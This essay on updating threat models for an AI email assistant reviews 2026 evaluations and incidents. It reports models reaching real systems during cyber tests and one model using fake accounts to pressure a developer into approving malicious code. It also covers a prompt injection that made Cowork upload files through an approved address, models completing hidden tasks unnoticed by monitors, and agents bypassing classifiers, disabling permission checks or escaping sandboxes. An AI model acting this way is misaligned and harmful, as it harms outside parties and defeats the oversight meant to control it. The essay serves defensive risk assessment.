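A system's risk can rise even if its owner changes nothing, because attackers get new models too. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested whether OpenAI's models could find and use an attack path by themselves in a simulated company network. The network had already been through threat modelling and a security design review, and it had no deliberately planted way in.

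EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 tests before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. An assessor who had tested the network with the oldest model would have had good reason to rate a successful attack as unlikely, but would have reached the opposite conclusion with either of the newer ones.

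AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so an attacker using the public product would find the attack harder. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one with staff who respond. But the attacker's capability is an input to NIST's method, and the experiment shows how much that input can change while the defender's system and threat model stay the same.

### Learning something new about an old system

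Sometimes a threat model must be updated only because the owner has learned something new. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

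Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search had missed some transcripts. The company found them in August and discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Any threat model that relied on "this test has no internet access" had contained a false assumption for about seven months. The rating needed to change once the incident was discovered, even though the facts about January had not changed.

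When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so these runs don't directly contradict the June assessment, but they show that the tests available at release had left out something important.

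A threat model may also need updating when someone discovers that a control blocks less than expected. Anthropic let Cowork send data only to approved internet addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could lead the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now thinks of each approved address as permission to use every function available there. An owner who learned of this case would need to recheck every attack sequence they had considered blocked by an address list.

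### A rating that depends on limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. It raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later said that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but recent incidents had made the company less certain.

METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

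A rating based on a model's limited capability stops holding once models become capable enough. Good safeguards might still work on a stronger model, but the next model is meant to be more capable. Mythos 5.1 had been out for seven weeks when METR published its review, and Mythos 5.2 came out 20 days after the review. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger.

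Anthropic uses each system card to explain how a new model affects the latest risk report. For Mythos 5.1, the most interesting update concerned covert capabilities. One test measures how often a model completes a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well on this test as the earlier Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had switched to a stronger monitor since assessing Mythos Preview.

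| Model and monitor | Hidden tasks completed unnoticed, extended reasoning off | Extended reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, watched by Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1, watched by Claude Opus 4.8 | 22% | 13.9% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine its oversight, and left the rating at "low". Comparing each model together with its monitor is right, since the risk depends on both. It is less clear that the result supports the conclusion, because the new pair did noticeably worse in one of the two settings.

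Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such marginal decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes". He tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low, but on biological risk he wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the next threshold. Stating a threshold would help with misalignment too. If a company decides in advance that, say, 25% of tasks going unnoticed would end the "low" rating, it will be harder for it to explain away a result of 26%.

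The email assistant's owner can do the same on a smaller scale by writing next to each rating the fact it depends on. If a rating reads "Low, because the assistant can't send attachments", a later reader knows to reassess it if the assistant becomes able to send them.

### How quickly the guidance has changed

Published knowledge about threats also goes out of date. CSA released its addendum on agents for consultation in October 2025 and finished it in June 2026. In between, OWASP extended its list of threats to agents, and IMDA launched and then revised its framework.

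Lists of threats have become outdated much faster than the methods for assessing them, so they need replacing more often. An owner who learned to rate likelihood from NIST's 2012 guide can keep doing it the same way.

A new edition of a threat list rarely calls for a new threat model. The owner can compare the two editions and check each addition against the map. For example, OWASP's entry on protocols between agents is irrelevant to an email assistant that works alone, and the owner can record that reason in one line. If the company later connects the assistant to a supplier's booking agent, the owner can see from that line that the reason for skipping the entry no longer holds.

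### Three things people mean by "continuous"

Guidance often recommends "continuous" threat modelling. This can mean a review at fixed intervals, a review after every material change, or constant testing whose results feed back into the threat model, and these practices catch different problems.

Reviewing a threat model at regular intervals catches changes that build up slowly. For example, the assistant's memory may grow, or its users may stop reading approval requests, without any event that would prompt a review. Anthropic's regular risk reports are reviews of this kind, because they reassess all its current models together.

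A review after a material change catches sudden shifts, provided somebody has decided beforehand which changes count as material. A reasonable list for the email assistant follows.

| Change | What to look at again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Every likelihood that depends on the model's judgement |
| A new tool or a wider permission | The map, and any new route from untrusted text to a sensitive action |
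| An edit to the operator's instructions | The chance that the assistant exceeds its limits |
| Memory that lasts longer or that more people share | Sequences in which false information does harm later |
| An incident, a near miss or a relevant published attack | Whether its preconditions exist here |
| An assumption that turns out to be false | Every rating that relied on it |

The instructions are on this list because their wording can have large effects, even though editing a sentence feels much less serious than changing the model. In the Siren tests, Anthropic removed text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked. Five of the six models then reached outside the sandbox less often, by 23 to 26 percentage points. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most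 six points. A well-meaning employee who adds "you have full authority to get this done" could undo much of the benefit of a better model.

Ongoing monitoring can reveal events missing from a threat model. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models, and with Mythos 5.1 it caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, too rarely for a test of a few hundred scenarios to find them reliably. An analyst who hadn't considered that an agent might start a less restricted copy of itself could now add that threat to the model.

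Siren is an example of testing that changes the defences. O'Rahilly and Kaviani now run it on new Claude models before deployment, and they used it to tune auto mode, a feature that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. They also tested a tool for reporting weaknesses and a description of the sandbox and its rules. The description made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. With all three measures, the models reached outside it in at most 3.7% of scenarios.

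That figure probably overstates how well the measures work, because Anthropic tuned at least one of them with the same test it used to judge them, and fixed scenarios don't include an attacker who adapts. 杨 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, that Anthropic doesn't regard the measures as a substitute for configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

### What a small company can test

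Few companies can build anything like Siren, but most could keep a set of test messages and run them whenever something changes. The messages might include a stranger's instruction to forward a contract, a false claim of approval and an ambiguous request to delete old mail. The owner would run them on a copy of the assistant that has a copy of its real memory and cannot contact anyone outside.

A larger test set can rule out smaller failure rates. If the assistant passes 30 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, because an assistant that fails 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 30 (0.905<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.05). If it passes 300, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1%.

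Thirty tests are still enough to detect the kind of jump that Anthropic measured between models. An assistant that fails 3% of the time would fail about one of them, and one that fails 39% of the time would fail about 12. But a change from one failure to two could easily be chance. The owner would need around 1,500 tests of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 3% and 5%.

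### Objections to frequent updates

Updating only the affected entries largely keeps reviews from taking too much time. A new model doesn't change who can write to the mailbox, for example, so the map and most of the attack sequences can stay as they are while the owner retests the steps that depend on the model. A company that instead repeated the whole analysis for each of three models in five months would have little time for anything else, and people who dread the next review tend to do it badly.

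If each partial update compares the new model only with the last one, a series of small increases may never look alarming, even when the total is large. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's biology assessments. Each model is modestly better than the one before, and he isn't convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. An annual comparison with the original assessment would at least reveal a gradual increase.

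Frequent updating can also turn into chasing the news, which CSA's 2021 guide lists as a common mistake. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the email assistant's owner might have spent a month worrying about swarms of hacking agents while strangers' messages still reached a model that could send attachments. The owner can avoid this by asking what each new attack needs in order to work. If the assistant can't run code, a short note in the file is enough for reports of models escaping from sandboxes, while a dull report about misleading calendar invitations might require a change to the design.

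Updates also make ratings hard to compare over time. A plot of Anthropic's ratings would show the risk rising in August 2026, although the company had mainly become less certain. Changing a test causes a similar problem. On one of Anthropic's virology knowledge tests, Opus 5 originally scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test's software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but the update reversed the two models' ranking on this test.

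Running the old and new tests side by side once helps the owner see how much of a change in results comes from the test itself. The register should also record whether a rating moved because the system changed, the attackers changed, or someone learned something new. Some loss of comparability is worth accepting, because a consistent series of ratings has little value if it describes a model the company no longer uses.

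The last difficulty is that a vendor may change its product without telling anyone. The original system card for Fable 5 described new safeguards that would make the model worse at helping to develop competing frontier models. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News' *System Card* discussion page, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic revised its description of them two days after the release, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). Few email assistants would have triggered these safeguards, but the case shows that a vendor can deliberately make a model perform worse without the user knowing.

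Knowing a model's name may not be enough to tell which model is answering. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 if it is about biology. She adds that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. An update can therefore change how often an older model answers, and an owner who has assessed only the newest model has left out part of the system.

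An owner can't force a vendor to announce every change, but can record which model produced each answer, if the service reveals it, and run a few of the saved tests every night. A sudden run of failures would show that something had changed, though small or well-hidden changes would still go undetected.

Sometimes a vendor is forced to withdraw a model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, because of a US export-control directive. A company that had just moved its assistant to Fable 5 would have needed another model that day, with no time to assess it. It is worth testing a fallback model in advance and keeping its ratings in the same file.
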